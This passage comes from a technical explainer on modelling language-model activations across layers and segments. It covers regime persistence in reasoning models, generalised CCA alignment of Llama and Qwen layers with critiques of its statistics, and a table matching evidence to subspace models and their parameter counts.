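An encoder trained to keep neighbouring sentences together could produce persistent regimes by itself. To test this, Harrasse and colleagues retrained the encoder on random non-neighbouring sentences from the same solution, and the reasoning models still had the more persistent regimes in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference either. On problems that both versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved, a regime lasted 8.7 sentences on average in the reasoning version and 2.9 in the base version.

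Switching adds less to prediction here than in Carson and Reisizadeh's study. On two mathematics datasets, it raised the explained variance by 3.5 to 11.6 points over a single linear model. The gain was larger for the base model in all six pairs, even though the reasoning models had more persistent regimes. When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each solution, the gain became negative every time, so it depends on the order of the text.

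Replacing PCA with CEBRA usually means losing the linear projection, because most CEBRA encoders are nonlinear. A nonlinear encoder has no $k$ directions to compare by principal angles, no explained variance in the original space, and no simple way to convert a point in the plot back into an activation.

### A separate map from each layer

The loosest model drops the common basis altogether. Each layer gets its own linear map, chosen so that the same input lands in the same place from every layer. In generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA), the maps $W_\ell$ and the shared positions $G$ minimise

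$$\sum_\ell\lVert G-X_\ell W_\ell\rVert_F^2,\qquad G^\top G=I ,$$

where $X_\ell$ has one row per input. The fit takes the leading eigenvectors of the sum of the layers' projection matrices, as in the method for finding a shared core, except that these matrices act on a space with one dimension per input. Maps to 40 shared coordinates from 32 layers take 5.24 million numbers, about as many as separate bases.

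Xu and colleagues applied GCCA to six Llama and Qwen models. They gave each model up to 48 descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "dried grape", and recorded the last token's vector at every layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the leading principal components of early layers had little overlap with those of other layers, but from about layer 38 on, the overlap between layers was consistently high. When they fitted GCCA to layers 38 to 79, the layers' shared coordinates correlated almost perfectly.

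The near-perfect alignment and the low overlap therefore come from different parts of the network. The fit covered only layers 38 to 79, so the alignment doesn't show that early layers hold the same content in other directions. Within the fitted range, the maps changed gradually, and neighbouring layers had more similar maps than distant layers did.

This is evidence that the layers share content, but not that they share one projection. GCCA, like ordinary CCA, gives each layer its own map, so it ignores rotations between layers. The layers can share a projection only if their maps are also similar.

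A high alignment score is also nearly guaranteed. Each activation in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 coordinates, but the word list has only 1,854 concepts. With more coordinates than inputs, a linear map can send the inputs to any positions, so even layers of pure noise would align perfectly. Xu and colleagues add a small penalty that prevents an exact fit, and they keep only the roughly 1,180 dimensions that align better than when the concepts are shuffled. This shows that some correspondence exists, but the size of the correlation means little. Fitting the maps on half of the concepts and measuring the correlation on the other half would give a more reliable estimate.

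The number of inputs also explains at least part of why the alignment became markedly weaker when Xu and colleagues raised the number of shared dimensions to 2,048. The 1,854 concepts can't span 2,048 dimensions, so some of the extra ones had to be empty. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker alignment to less consistent information in the extra dimensions.

Their strongest evidence for shared content comes from comparing two sets of worked examples at the same layer. They used some of the concepts to learn a rotation from the first set's coordinates to the second's, then applied it to the difference between two other concepts in the first set. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rotated difference shifted the model's answer almost as much as a difference taken directly from the second set. A rotation can't stretch or squeeze the points to fit, so this is a stricter test than the alignment score.

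The comparison with random subspaces is less informative, because a random subspace is harder to beat when it has more dimensions. In Llama 3.1 70B, a random subspace of 1,180 dimensions holds 14% of a vector's squared length on average, and the GCCA subspace did far better. In Qwen2.5 3B, the shared subspace had 1,537 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and random subspaces often did as well or better. Xu and colleagues suggest as an explanation that smaller models represent concepts more diffusely, but a random subspace of that size holds 75% of the squared length on average, so it would be hard to beat in any model.

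GCCA is also a problem for drawing trajectories because it places each input at nearly the same point for every layer. The path barely moves, and the remaining movement is mostly fitting error. A less restrictive alternative is to project each layer onto its own leading directions and then rotate the result to match a reference layer as closely as possible. This preserves distances within each layer's projection, but it still hides any rotation shared by all the points.

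### Matching the evidence to a model

The table applies to measurements from held-out documents, taken after centring and scaling each segment and removing massive activations. The last column again refers to 32 segments in 4,096 dimensions, with 40 coordinates per token unless stated otherwise.

| Evidence | Model to try | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| The global basis keeps about as much variance in every segment as the segment's own basis | one global subspace | 162,240 |
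| Most directions appear in every segment, but each segment loses something different under the global basis | shared core of 30 directions and 10 specific ones | 1.42 million |
| The segments share the same directions but rank them differently | global basis of higher rank, such as 80 | 321,280 |
| Separate bases fit well in long segments and badly in short ones | shrinkage towards the global covariance | 5.19 million, with less freedom |
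| Overlap falls steadily with distance, and all the bases together span about 80 dimensions | one geodesic | 324,480 |
| Overlap falls steadily, but the pace or the direction of turning changes | geodesic in three pieces, or separate bases with a smoothness penalty | 648,960, or 5.19 million with less freedom |
| The global basis keeps the variance, but the errors of a single linear rule fall into distinct groups | fixed basis with four regimes | 172,092 |
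| Maps fitted on some inputs align the layers on other inputs, but the layers' subspaces have little overlap | a separate map from each layer | 5.24 million |
| Subspaces have little overlap, and the maps fail on new inputs | separate bases | 5.19 million |
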